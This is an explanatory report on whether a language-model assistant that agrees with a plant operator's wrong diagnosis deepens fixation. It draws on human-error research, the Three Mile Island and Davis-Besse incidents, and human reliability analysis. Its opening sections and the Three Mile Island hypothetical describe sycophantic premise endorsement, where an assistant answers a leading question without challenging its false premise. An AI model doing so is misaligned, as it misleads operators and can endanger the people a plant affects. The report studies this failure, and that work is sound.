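# Does a language-model assistant that agrees with an operator's wrong diagnosis deepen fixation?

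## What are diagnostic fixation and sycophantic agreement?

Diagnostic fixation occurs when people running a complicated system settle on an explanation of a fault and keep it after the evidence has turned against it. In sycophantic agreement, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, endorses a user's wrong claim that it would not have made unprompted. Both could occur in a control room. Plant operators already use alarms, procedures, piping diagrams and trends to decide how to recover from a fault, and *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models could support those decisions. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exam for prospective operators of American reactors.

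In a hypothetical case, a pump sends cooling water through a jacket around a chemical reactor, and one night the pump's flow reading drops by a third. The flow transmitter, which sends this reading to the control room, failed last month, so the operator asks the assistant, "Why is the flow transmitter on the cooling pump reading low again?" The assistant replies that transmitters of this kind often read low when their sensing lines plug, and explains how to flush the lines. But the reading is correct. Debris is clogging the strainer at the pump's inlet, so the reactor is getting less water.

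In this report, an operator is a trained person who monitors and controls a hazardous process, and an assistant is a language model that the operator questions in ordinary words. The idea that the transmitter is bad is a hypothesis, a candidate explanation of the fault. It becomes a diagnosis once the operator accepts it and acts on it. *De-diagnosis and the problem of revisability in adult ADHD and autism* describes a clinical diagnosis as an inference to the best available explanation, "provisional by construction". The same description applies to the diagnosis of a faulty pump.

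The operator's message is a leading question, meaning that its wording suggests the answer the operator expects. It presupposes that the transmitter has failed. A stated hypothesis is an explanation that a question asserts or presupposes. By contrast, a passive alarm, such as the high-temperature alarm, will sound if the reactor gets hot enough, whatever the operator believes or has asked.

The operator can also settle the matter easily by checking the motor current. A centrifugal pump generally draws less current when it moves less water, whereas a bad transmitter would not change the current. A drop in current is therefore discriminating evidence, meaning an observation much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals.

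### Fixation

So far the operator has made a mistake but is not fixated. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) reserve that word for people who maintain an inappropriate judgment or action "in the face of opportunities to revise". The error must persist over time, and there must be missed opportunities, meaning available or potentially available cues that could have started a revision if somebody had noticed and interpreted them properly. Suppose that half an hour later the motor current is down, the reactor is warming, and a technician has flushed the sensing lines without changing the reading. If the operator now orders a second flush, both criteria are met.

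The first guess was reasonable. Woods and colleagues stress that the initial assessment in a fixation usually fits the partial information people have at that stage. Because incidents develop over time, operators have to commit to provisional assessments, and some of these will turn out wrong. This problem is worse when one fault looks like another. In these "garden path" problems, early cues strongly suggest a plausible wrong answer, and the cues that point to the right one come later and are usually weaker. Last month's transmitter failure is one such misleading cue. The error in these cases comes from applying a way of reasoning that works most of the time to a problem it doesn't suit.

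Fixation differs from ignorance. An operator who never learned that motor current follows flow cannot use current as a cue, and training would fix that. Fixated people generally know enough, and the right answer looks obvious even to them once someone points it out. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomized medical trial with simulated patients, supports the distinction. Among participants who started from a wrong diagnosis, those who escaped it and those who did not were alike in experience, knowledge and personality. Asking a few specific questions seems to have made the difference. The trial took place at a single centre, and the distinction is not sharp in any case, since Woods and colleagues count failure to recall relevant knowledge among the possible causes of fixation.

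Woods and colleagues report three patterns of fixation that De Keyser and Woods described in 1990. In "everything but that", people run through many hypotheses but never consider the correct one, so they jump from action to action and their behaviour looks incoherent rather than stubborn. In "this and nothing else", they stick to one strategy or goal and repeat the same action or recheck the same readings. They often notice that nothing is working but don't change course. The operator who flushes the lines again fits this pattern. In "everything is O.K.", they don't react to the change at all, and explain away each sign that something is wrong. An agreeable assistant could reinforce any of these patterns. In "everything but that", it might even agree with each of a crew's wrong hypotheses in turn.

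Fixation is harder to identify afterwards than these descriptions suggest. Some contrary readings are false alarms that a good operator ignores, and an operator who chases every signal never forms a coherent picture. To say that someone missed an opportunity, an investigator needs a standard for when the cue should have registered, and the investigator already knows the outcome. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, recount a study in which anaesthesiologists who read descriptions of identical care rated it substandard when the patient had come to harm and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Accident reports probably make fixation look more common and more foolish than it was, which matters for the example that both works name, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island.

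### Confirmation bias and the 2-4-6 task

Researchers have used the term "confirmation bias" loosely, for quite different ways of favouring whatever fits one's existing belief. Fixated crews discount contrary evidence they already have. The best-known experiment on confirmation bias studied an earlier step, when people choose what evidence to look for.

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set obeyed it. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers rising by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12.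 Such sets obey both rules, so Wason said yes each time.

Six students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 first announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. On average, the six tried eight sets before their first announcement, and the 22 tried fewer than four. Wason also calculated the ratio of sets that broke a student's own stated reasons to sets that fitted them. It averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22.

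The students' responses to being told their rule was wrong bear more directly on fixation. In more than half the cases, the next set a student tried still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. One man, told that "an ascending series with regular steps" was wrong, immediately announced the same rule again in longer words. Yet ten of the 22 got the right rule at their very next announcement, so a clear "no" from somebody who knew the answer helped many of them. Wason remarked that in real life "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". An operator who asks an assistant about a diagnosis is looking for something like that authority, but a sycophantic assistant would have told those 22 students that they were right.

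It is tempting to conclude that people should always try to refute themselves. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that this is too simple. They renamed what Wason's students did the positive test strategy: testing a hypothesis by looking for what one should see if it is true. A positive test can still come out "no", and often it is the test most likely to do so. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property in question, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Write z⁺ for the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ for the chance that a negative test (looking where the hypothesis predicts nothing) refutes it. Then, approximately,

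z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

If one case in ten has the property, a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative one to expose an error. For example, someone with a theory about who catches a rare disease learns more by examining the people the theory puts at risk than by examining everybody else. Positive testing is therefore sensible when the target is rare and the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the target does. It fails when the true rule covers every case the hypothesis covers and more, as "rising" does with "rising by two". In that situation z⁺ is zero, so no number of positive tests will expose the error.

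Klayman and Ha's algebra concerns general rules, so it does not apply directly to an operator explaining a single event, but their practical advice to choose the check most likely to prove you wrong still applies. The operator could search the maintenance log for last month's transmitter failure. This positive test will succeed, but the log would read the same if the strainer were clogged. Checking that the motor current has stayed steady is also a positive test, and it would reveal the mistake in seconds. Klayman and Ha think people default to positive testing when mental demands are high, as they are in a control room during a fault. The order of events may add to the problem. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* links anchoring on an early feature of a case to delay in reaching the correct diagnosis, and notes that confirmation bias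 is more likely when information arrives piece by piece.

### What it means for a model to agree

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to produce likely continuations of a given text. Developers then adjust it, commonly using ratings from people who compare its answers, until the continuations read as helpful replies. The user's question, including its presuppositions, is part of the text that shapes the answer. *Sycophancy*, an entry in an online wiki about AI in nuclear operations, traces the problem to raters who prefer answers that agree with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, also attribute the agreeableness of chatbots partly to this training. They write that a chatbot asked whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?" will probably say yes, and that it will probably also say yes if asked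 whether they are getting shorter.

Agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, because users are often right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model repeats a false claim, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 is 5, and answers correctly when the question is worded neutrally. The second condition excludes errors that come from ignorance. For the pump, the neutral version would give the assistant the same readings and ask what could explain them. If the assistant names the strainer in that version but the sensing lines in reply to the leading question, the agreement is sycophantic. If it blames the transmitter both times, it is wrong but not sycophantic, which is just as bad for the reactor but needs a different fix. The test is awkward to apply to real faults, because a sensible neutral answer is usually a ranked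 list of causes rather than a single number.

In the invented exchange, the assistant never states that the transmitter has failed, but it explains why transmitters read low without questioning that premise. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call this premise endorsement. They would label an answer sycophantic if the user gives a cue, such as a leading question, the answer shifts toward it, and the shift reduces accuracy or scrutiny, for instance by omitting relevant alternatives. They don't require the answer to be false. A fixated crew is wrong by definition, so the narrower sense suits this question, provided it includes premise endorsement as well as outright agreement.

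Flattery is a separate behaviour from sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and that they could increase either one with little effect on the other. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) later measured excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on moral reasoning and 0.3% of its answers on chemistry. An assistant in a chemical plant may well sound dry and technical, but that tone is no evidence that it will contradict an operator.

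Sycophantic agreement also doesn't require the assistant to invent facts. Batista and Griffiths distinguish hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, from sycophancy, which skews the selection of information toward what the user already believes. Everything the assistant wrote about plugged sensing lines may be true, so an operator could check each sentence against the manual and find nothing wrong.

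### The amplification claim

The wiki entry on *Sycophancy* describes a loop in which the operator trusts the assistant, the assistant agrees, and the operator grows more confident whether or not the diagnosis is correct. It offers no experimental evidence. A testable version of the claim is that a crew with a wrong diagnosis keeps it longer with the assistant than without it, measured from when the first discriminating evidence appears on the panel to when the crew drops the diagnosis. Higher confidence alone would not confirm this.

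The obvious experiment is to lead crews in a simulator to the same wrong diagnosis and give a random half of them an assistant. The medical trial on wrong prior diagnoses shows that randomized studies of diagnostic error are feasible in simulation. Nobody appears to have run one with control-room operators and a language model, so this report has to break the claim into steps that can be tested with other evidence.

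A model could deepen fixation by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis, if its agreement makes the operator surer or leads them to stop checking other instruments. An operator who recognizes that the answer only repeats the diagnosis in their question has no reason to be swayed, but one who takes it for a second opinion does. Woods and colleagues report that breaking a fixation usually takes a person with a fresh point of view. An assistant can easily seem to offer one, even when it has taken its view from the operator's leading question.

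The remaining link is that nothing else corrects the error in time. Specialists use the term "recovery" for detecting and correcting an error before it does harm. A plant has many means of recovery, such as alarms, procedures and colleagues. Vyas and colleagues propose a design with an external validator that checks every action the model suggests before it reaches the plant. How much that would help depends on the mistake. Flushing a sensing line is safe, so a validator could approve it while the strainer went on clogging.

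Even if every link holds on a given night, the assistant has done harm only if the crew would have changed its mind sooner without it. Some crews would have stayed fixated just as long. Others might ask the same leading question, get an answer that mentions the strainer, and be better off.

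## What happened at Three Mile Island, and was it fixation?

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The crew believed that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. Woods and colleagues cite the accident as an example of fixation. Mike Derivan, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, argues instead that the crew did what their training had taught them to do. He was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio, when its relief valve stuck open in 1977.

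### The parts of the plant

A reactor of this type has two loops of water. Pumps push the water in the first loop, called the coolant, through the hot core and on to the steam generators, where it heats the water in the second loop. That water boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The first loop runs at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi), which normally keeps the coolant liquid even though it is very hot.

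The pressurizer is a tank that opens into the first loop. It holds water at the bottom and steam at the top, and the steam absorbs changes in volume when the coolant swells or shrinks. The crew also used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water the whole loop contained. According to *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle*, from the American Nuclear Society (ANS), they had no other direct indication. If the pressurizer fills completely, the plant has "gone solid". Pressure then becomes hard to control, and the plant may be damaged.

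The relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens when pressure gets too high and lets steam out through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. If the valve sticks open, the crew can close a backup called the block valve. If pressure in the loop falls too far, emergency injection starts automatically, and two large pumps force in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

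### The first eight minutes

Just after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Without fresh water to carry heat away, the reactor coolant warmed and expanded. Within seconds the pressure reached 2,255 psi, about 100 above normal, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6 percent of the earlier amount, and the plant still had to remove it.

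Pressure then fell. At 13 seconds it reached 2,205 psi, where the relief valve should have closed, but the valve stuck open. The crew concluded that it had shut because a light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open it had gone off. The light did not show the valve's position.

Meanwhile the crew had a second fault. Emergency pumps had started, to supply water to the steam generators, but closed valves blocked both lines. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed, one of which was behind a yellow maintenance tag. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator named Craig Faust found the closed valves and opened them. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew while they were forming their first idea of what was wrong.

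That idea came from the pressurizer. At 48 seconds its water level began to rise, although pressure was still falling. At two minutes pressure dropped sharply and emergency injection started, while the level kept rising. The crew concluded that the injection pumps were overfilling the system. About two and a half minutes later another operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had led him to believe "that the high pressure injection was excessive".

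In fact the loop was losing water from the top of the pressurizer. After five and a half minutes, the pressure had dropped so low that the coolant began to boil inside the reactor. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. Similarly, when someone opens a shaken bottle of lemonade, foam rises to the top of the neck, and anyone who could see only the neck would think the bottle was full.

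The crew took the even higher level as further evidence of too much water and began draining coolant through the let-down line, a pipe for removing water from the loop. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, reports that 700 gallons a minute were flowing out through the relief valve and more than 100 through the let-down line, while only 50 were coming in. Those figures probably describe an early peak, since about 32,000 gallons, over a third of all the coolant, were lost in the first 100 minutes, an average of about 320 a minute.

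The crew's remedy therefore produced more of the evidence that had misled them. The less water they let in, the more the coolant boiled, and the boiling kept the level high. They could not have discovered the mistake by watching the level, but they could have discovered it from the pressure, which should have been high if the loop was overfull. However, they had also learned to expect a leak to lower pressure and level together. High level with low pressure matched neither an overfull loop nor a leak as they understood it, and they relied on the level.

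### The contrary readings

Over the next two hours the crew saw, or could have seen, many other signs of a leak.

| Time | What the crew saw | What they made of it | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | Drain pipe well above 200°F | A valve that always leaked a little, plus leftover heat | The relief valve was open |
| From 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the containment building's sump, then a report of more than six feet of water there | Water of unknown origin, possibly radioactive, so they stopped pumping it out of the building | Coolant had overflowed from the drain tank |
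| From about 4:20 | Neutron detectors reading higher than normal | They did not know what it meant | Steam was displacing water in the core, and more neutrons were getting out |
| About the same time | Heat and pressure rising in the containment building | A need for cooling, so they turned on fans | Steam was escaping through the relief valve |
| From about 5:00 | Coolant pumps shaking severely | A danger to the pumps, so they shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

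The drain pipe was the plainest of these. One of the plant's emergency procedures gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of about 230°F, and the recorded data went as high as 285°F. But the pipe had been hot for a long time because the relief valve or another valve near it leaked slightly. Zewe had seen about 198°F in the logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. He also knew that the valve had opened at the start, so he expected the pipe to take a while to cool. Each of these explanations is sensible, but together they left the crew without a temperature that they had settled on in advance as a warning.

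The drain tank might have alerted the operators to the leak. Its pressure rose until a safety disc burst at 4:15 and coolant spilled onto the building's floor. But the tank's gauges were on a panel behind the main one, so an operator had to walk round to read them.

UCS writes that the operators did not question where the water in the building was coming from. This is a little unfair to Frederick. When a colleague in the next building telephoned about the sump, Frederick checked the level on the control room computer and got the same answer. He then recommended stopping the sump pumps because he did not know the source of the water and didn't want to send it outside. He clearly saw that the water was unexplained and dealt with the risk it posed, but the crew did not go on to ask what it implied about the reactor. When the coolant pumps began to shake, they again dealt with the symptom without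 asking what it implied. Both responses were competent, but the second stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

### The alarms and the printer

Within minutes of the first alarm, 100 had gone off, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Faust later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

A computer printer also logged the alarms in order, which should have helped the crew reconstruct what had happened. But it fell more than two and a half hours behind, and at one point it jammed and lost information. With that lag, an alarm from 4:15 would print at about 6:45, after the leak had ended.

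The sump alarm sounded automatically 11 minutes into the accident and was a clear sign of a leak or break, but it did not change the crew's diagnosis. Operators' beliefs affect how they interpret an alarm, even though they don't affect whether it sounds. This one also sounded among a hundred others.

### How the valve came to be closed

George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45. He saw at once that the readings did not fit together, and later testified that he had "never seen pressurizer level go high and peg in the high range" while pressure was low. But he did not identify the leak either, so a newcomer's view of the readings was evidently not enough to find it.

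Shortly after 6:00, Kunder joined a telephone conference with two managers and Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor. According to Rogers's own account, Rogers asked whether the block valve was shut. Kunder didn't know and sent someone to find out, and the answer came back that it was shut. The operators closed the valve at 6:22, so the answer was wrong if it came before then.

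Rogers's question may not have been the reason they closed the valve. Frederick testified that they closed it at the suggestion of a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also that they closed it because he and the other operators could think of nothing else to do. The evidence doesn't settle which account is right. It gives some support to the usual story, in which a newcomer sees what the tired crew cannot, since Rogers and the incoming supervisor were both outside the original four-man crew. Rogers asked about the position of one particular valve and took no view about how much water the reactor held, so somebody could have answered him correctly without first giving up the crew's diagnosis.

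Closing the valve at 6:22 stopped the leak, but it does not seem to have changed the crew's understanding. The reactor still needed water. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been above the water, with parts of it at 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. The operators did not turn emergency injection fully back on until about 7:20, and then ran it for only 18 minutes. Using the correct action of closing the valve to mark the end of the fixation would therefore probably date it too early.

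### The case for fixation and the case against

The case for fixation looks strong by Woods and colleagues' criteria of persistence and missed opportunities. The crew held the wrong assessment for hours while cues that could have overturned it kept arriving. They explained some cues away, as with the drain pipe, and acted on others without connecting them.

Derivan starts with the crew's decision to cut back injection, because everyone agrees that the accident would have been minor if they had left the pumps on. He says Babcock & Wilcox taught operators to control injection by the pressurizer level, which was correct for a small leak from the water-filled part of the system. The rule was wrong for a leak from the steam at the top of the pressurizer, because such a leak makes the level rise. Neither Babcock & Wilcox nor its competitor Westinghouse had understood this, and Babcock & Wilcox's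 simulator did not reproduce the effect. Operators who did not apply the rule would fail their certification exam. A former operator from another Babcock & Wilcox plant, replying to Derivan, remembers the same training and penalty, with a cutoff at a pressurizer level of 290 inches.

His most persuasive example is the failure of an automatic system. At the Beznau plant in Switzerland, Westinghouse had designed emergency injection to start only when pressure and pressurizer level were both low. In August 1974 a relief valve stuck open there, the level rose, and the injection did not start. Fixation can't explain this failure, because it didn't involve an operator's judgment. The designers had made the same false assumption that Babcock & Wilcox taught operators, that a loss of coolant would lower the level along with the pressure.

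Official findings support part of this. The President's Commission, which reported on the accident in October 1979, judged the plant's training program to be poor. It also found that a candidate could fail the emergency procedures section of the licensing exam and still pass. The Essex Corporation, which studied human factors for a separate inquiry by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was harsher. In a summary that Derivan reproduces, it found that the operators had been "exposed to training material but they certainly were not trained". It also found that they lacked skill in diagnosis and in forming hypotheses, and did not understand what was happening despite a deluge of detail.

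Derivan welcomes Essex's finding, but it doesn't entirely fit his argument. He describes operators who had thoroughly learned a wrong rule, while Essex describes operators who had never learned how to work out a fault for which they had no rule. Both can be true, and the second problem probably mattered more as the morning went on. A rule about injection explains why Frederick cut back the pumps at four and a half minutes. It doesn't explain why the operators drew no conclusion from a pipe at 285°F an hour later, even though the plant's own procedures linked a hot pipe to an open valve. Derivan concedes that "tunnel vision" compounded the effects of the training.

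He also suspects that the official investigators understood all this and chose not to say so, to keep out of a coming lawsuit between the plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox and to avoid raising doubts about other reactors. He offers this as his own inference, without documentary evidence, and the argument about training doesn't depend on it.

The two readings conflict less than their proponents suggest, because they mostly concern different parts of the morning. Training and instruments account for the crew's first diagnosis and much of its plausibility. Fixation describes the crew's later failure to revise that diagnosis, and does not imply that they were careless. The readings do conflict over the remedy. If the problem was a false rule, correcting the rule should be enough, but if it was that the crew stopped revising, crews will do so again with some other fault.

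An assistant could have misled the crew through either ignorance or sycophancy. Suppose they had been able to question one in 1979 that drew on the manufacturer's manuals. If Frederick had asked neutrally what a rising pressurizer level meant during injection, it would probably have told him that the system was filling up, an error from ignorance. But if Zewe had asked, "How long does the drain pipe take to cool after the relief valve shuts?", he would have been assuming that the valve was closed. An assistant with access to the plant's procedures could have replied that 200°F was a sign of an open valve. A sycophantic assistant would have explained, accurately, how slowly hot pipes cool.

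### Davis-Besse, 1977

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is an incident at the Davis-Besse reactor on 24 September 1977, 18 months before the accident. The reactor lost part of the water supply to its steam generators, its relief valve stuck open, and pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose. The crew turned off emergency injection, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. Five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it, and according to Derivan, all five thought it was right.

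They then found the leak, in two steps according to Devanney's later retelling, *A Little Background*. At about 10 minutes Derivan realized that pressure had stopped falling because the coolant was boiling, and that the bubbles were pushing water into the pressurizer. He still didn't know why. At 23 minutes he heard that pressure in the containment building was rising, inferred that steam was escaping into it, and ordered the block valve closed. The President's Commission puts the closure at about 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck.

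At Three Mile Island, pressure in the containment building was also rising about 20 minutes in, and the crew turned on the fans. The same cue led Derivan's crew to the valve. By the time he saw it, Derivan had stopped trusting the level reading and was looking for a cause, so the rising pressure gave him the explanation he was looking for.

He attributes this to having a slow period in which he could think, staying back from the controls, and his boss taking over one of the panels to give the crew extra hands. As far as he can tell from their timeline, the men at Three Mile Island almost never got a break. It was also his first emergency shutdown at a commercial reactor, so he had no habits to fall back on, and when the plant did not behave as his training predicted, he thought, "I smell a rat". Davis-Besse had about 800 alarms, about 300 of which were flashing within five minutes, so the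 number of alarms does not explain the difference between the two crews.

The comparison is good evidence that training caused the initial error, since two crews at different plants made it independently. It is weaker evidence that the second crew could have corrected the error as the first did. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent power, so its core produced much less leftover heat and the accident developed more slowly, giving the crew more time to think. Derivan is also recalling events from more than three decades earlier, and he has a stake in them because one of the official reports accused him by name of operator error. Still, his crew identified the leak despite the same training, so training cannot be the only reason the Three Mile Island crew took so much longer.

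Derivan reports that his crew hesitated to restart injection even after they had correctly worked out why the level was off the scale. They hesitated purely because of that level and what they had learned about it.

Babcock & Wilcox had far longer to reconsider. On 1 November 1977 an engineer named Kelly wrote a memo pointing out that the Davis-Besse crew had stopped injection without regard to pressure, and suggested new guidelines. Nine days later, after consulting the training department, a colleague named Walters replied that the operators had responded correctly. Walters still assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse. The President's Commission found that the company and the NRC had both investigated the incident and had disregarded several such warnings. Nobody passed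 these warnings on to the crew at Three Mile Island. Derivan recalls that Babcock & Wilcox corrected how its simulator showed the level moving less than a month after the accident there.

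## How does human reliability analysis treat a wrong diagnosis that persists?

The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same wrong diagnosis, but only the Davis-Besse crew corrected it in time. Anyone who assesses a plant's risk has to estimate in advance how likely a crew is to misread a fault, and how likely it is to then fail to discover the mistake. They do this with human reliability analysis, the part of risk assessment that identifies possible human errors and estimates how likely they are. One of its most widely used methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), comes from Sandia National Laboratories' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

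### How an analyst represents a wrong diagnosis

Analysts define a human failure event as the crew's failure to carry out an action that the plant needs. For the clogged strainer, the event might be "operators fail to restore cooling water before the reactor overheats". The definition doesn't specify why they fail. The operators might blame the transmitter, notice the low flow too late, or find the strainer and then open the wrong valve.

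A THERP analyst would break the task into steps, draw them as a branching tree and give each branch a probability. A much simplified version for the pump is

P(failure) = d × r + (1 − d) × e

where d is the chance that the crew's first diagnosis is wrong, r is the chance that nobody corrects it in time, and e is the chance that a crew with the right diagnosis still botches the repair. Fixation belongs in r. If r is 1, a wrong diagnosis always leads to failure. When an analyst sets r below 1 because a supervisor or a later alarm might expose the mistake, the reduction is known as recovery credit. An assistant could affect d as well, by suggesting a wrong diagnosis to a crew that had none, but the claim about fixation concerns r.

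For a long time, analysts mostly omitted errors of this kind. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992), in *INTENT*, give two reasons: decision errors are hard to anticipate, and there was no method for estimating their probabilities from existing data. Analysts can easily list the steps a crew might skip, but a crew with a wrong diagnosis may do something not on the list, such as cutting back emergency injection during a leak.

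Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, calls such an act a commission error. He defines this as an action, as opposed to an inaction, that has an effect the person did not intend or one that is inappropriate "considering the situation in hindsight". A departure from procedure can also prove right in hindsight. In a later emergency at Davis-Besse, the operators departed from a written procedure because they believed another plan was safer, and their plan worked. According to Dougherty, the regulator shut the plant for 14 months over the violation, and the utility rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done. A crew that holds to its own view against instructions is therefore not necessarily fixated, and an analyst cannot count every departure from procedure as a mistake.

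### From available time to context

One early approach, the time-reliability curve, gives the chance that a crew has still not responded correctly after a given number of minutes. Alan Swain, who co-wrote the THERP handbook, used a curve with a median of about four minutes, the time by which half of all crews would have responded. The estimated chance of failure keeps shrinking after that, and Dougherty objects that it becomes "incredibly low" once a crew has more than three to five times the median. Some analysts worked around this by setting a minimum probability, such as 0.00001, or by not lowering the estimate any further after an hour or two.

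With a median of four minutes, the estimates become implausible between 12 and 20 minutes. The relief valve at Three Mile Island stayed open for more than 140 minutes, and on a curve of this kind the crew's failure would probably have appeared almost impossible. One accident can't refute a small probability, but the curve wrongly assigns the same value to extra minutes whether the crew is still looking for an explanation or thinks it has one. This matters for fixation because a crew that is sure about the transmitter will spend the extra half hour flushing sensing lines.

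Breaking a task into steps has drawbacks too. Dougherty complains that nothing tells the analyst when to stop subdividing, and that analysts add the effects of stress, training and so on wherever it suits them. He argues for building the analysis around context, meaning both the plant's condition and what the operators want and believe. Several later methods moved in that direction. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, count ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) among them and describe it as an attempt to place unsafe acts within the plant's wider operating conditions.

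An analyst who thinks this way looks for circumstances in which a competent crew would believe the wrong action was right. Three Mile Island had several, including the misleading valve light, the drain pipe that was always hot, and the training on pressurizer level. These helped produce the crew's mindset, and an analyst could have found all of them before the accident.

The drawback is that someone still has to turn the circumstances into a number. Xiao and colleagues note that ATHEANA and similar methods relied heavily on expert judgment and handled changing situations poorly. They looked for firmer evidence in 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. The odds that operators had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high when the event involved a problem with the control interface. This is only an association, and the data leave out most cases in which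 operators noticed and fixed a confusing display, because those are seldom reported.

### Cognitive mechanisms

The NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG-2114, 2016) tries to explain why crews misunderstand a situation. Its team reviewed thousands of papers and technical reports, from laboratory experiments to field studies. The central idea is the frame, a person's current understanding of the situation. A frame explains the data the person already has and guides the search for more.

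When a reading doesn't fit their frame, people can change the frame or dismiss the reading. Dismissing it is correct if the instrument is broken, but people may also "maintain their current frame despite evidence that indicates the frame is incorrect". The NRC team calls this a fixation error and, based on control-room simulations, describes it as "a very important class of errors in the control room".

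The review links persistence to two mechanisms. First, a wrong mental model is hard to dislodge because "new information is interpreted in light of the model". Second, people tend to "seek out evidence that confirms their current position" and disregard evidence against it. Both could operate in a single exchange with an assistant, where the operator's belief about the transmitter shapes the question and then how the operator reads the reply.

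Experience has mixed effects. Experts have seen more faulty instruments than novices, so they question data more readily, and the team suggests that this may make them more confident in their frames and more prone to fixation. The operator at the pump suspects the transmitter because they dealt with it last month. But experts can also keep two or three explanations in mind at once and look for a reading that would distinguish between them, such as the motor current.

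People tend to notice information that flatly contradicts their understanding, and then realize that one or the other must be wrong. But they miss information that merely looks irrelevant, and so keep their wrong understanding. An assistant that discusses only sensing lines gives the operator no reason to think that motor current is relevant.

The review also lists the opposite failure, in which people abandon a correct frame because they believe faulty data. An assistant that challenged every diagnosis would risk causing this failure.

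These mechanisms have no probabilities attached. The team also limited its review of understanding to cases where the operators' experience and procedures are adequate for a full assessment of the plant. That limit would exclude Three Mile Island, where the training included a false rule. It also fits poorly with one of the review's own examples, the Crystal River 3 reactor. A valve there stuck open and kept spraying water into the pressurizer, which slowly lowered the pressure, while the control panel showed the valve as closed. The procedures did not prompt anyone to check it. The operators could not explain the falling pressure, so they raised the reactor's power to push it back up, and after the reactor shut down automatically they temporarily bypassed some safety features. A senior shift superintendent then thought through the possible causes and closed another valve on the spray line,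 which solved the problem.

The NRC team classifies this case under incorrect data rather than a wrongly preserved frame. That seems right, because the crew had no settled explanation to defend. A correct valve indicator would probably have corrected their diagnosis, whereas a fixated crew might have explained it away.

### Who breaks a fixation

If crews tend to preserve a wrong frame, recovery may have to come from someone else. Woods and colleagues found that it usually takes a person with a fresh point of view. They base this on data about successful and failed revisions from work that Woods and others published in 1987. They describe a general pattern but give no rate, so an analyst can't use the finding as a value for r in the formula. Not every newcomer brings about recovery, as George Kunder's arrival at Three Mile Island showed.

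Woods and colleagues want the newcomer to bring a view "unbiased by the immediate context". They say a plant can get one by bringing in someone with a different background, appointing a devil's advocate, or having some team members form their assessment separately from the others. Separation only works if it happens before those people hear the existing diagnosis. A colleague who walks into the control room and hears "the transmitter's gone again" has already lost some of their fresh perspective. Woods and colleagues also recommend better displays, because poor feedback about the state of the process often contributes to fixation.

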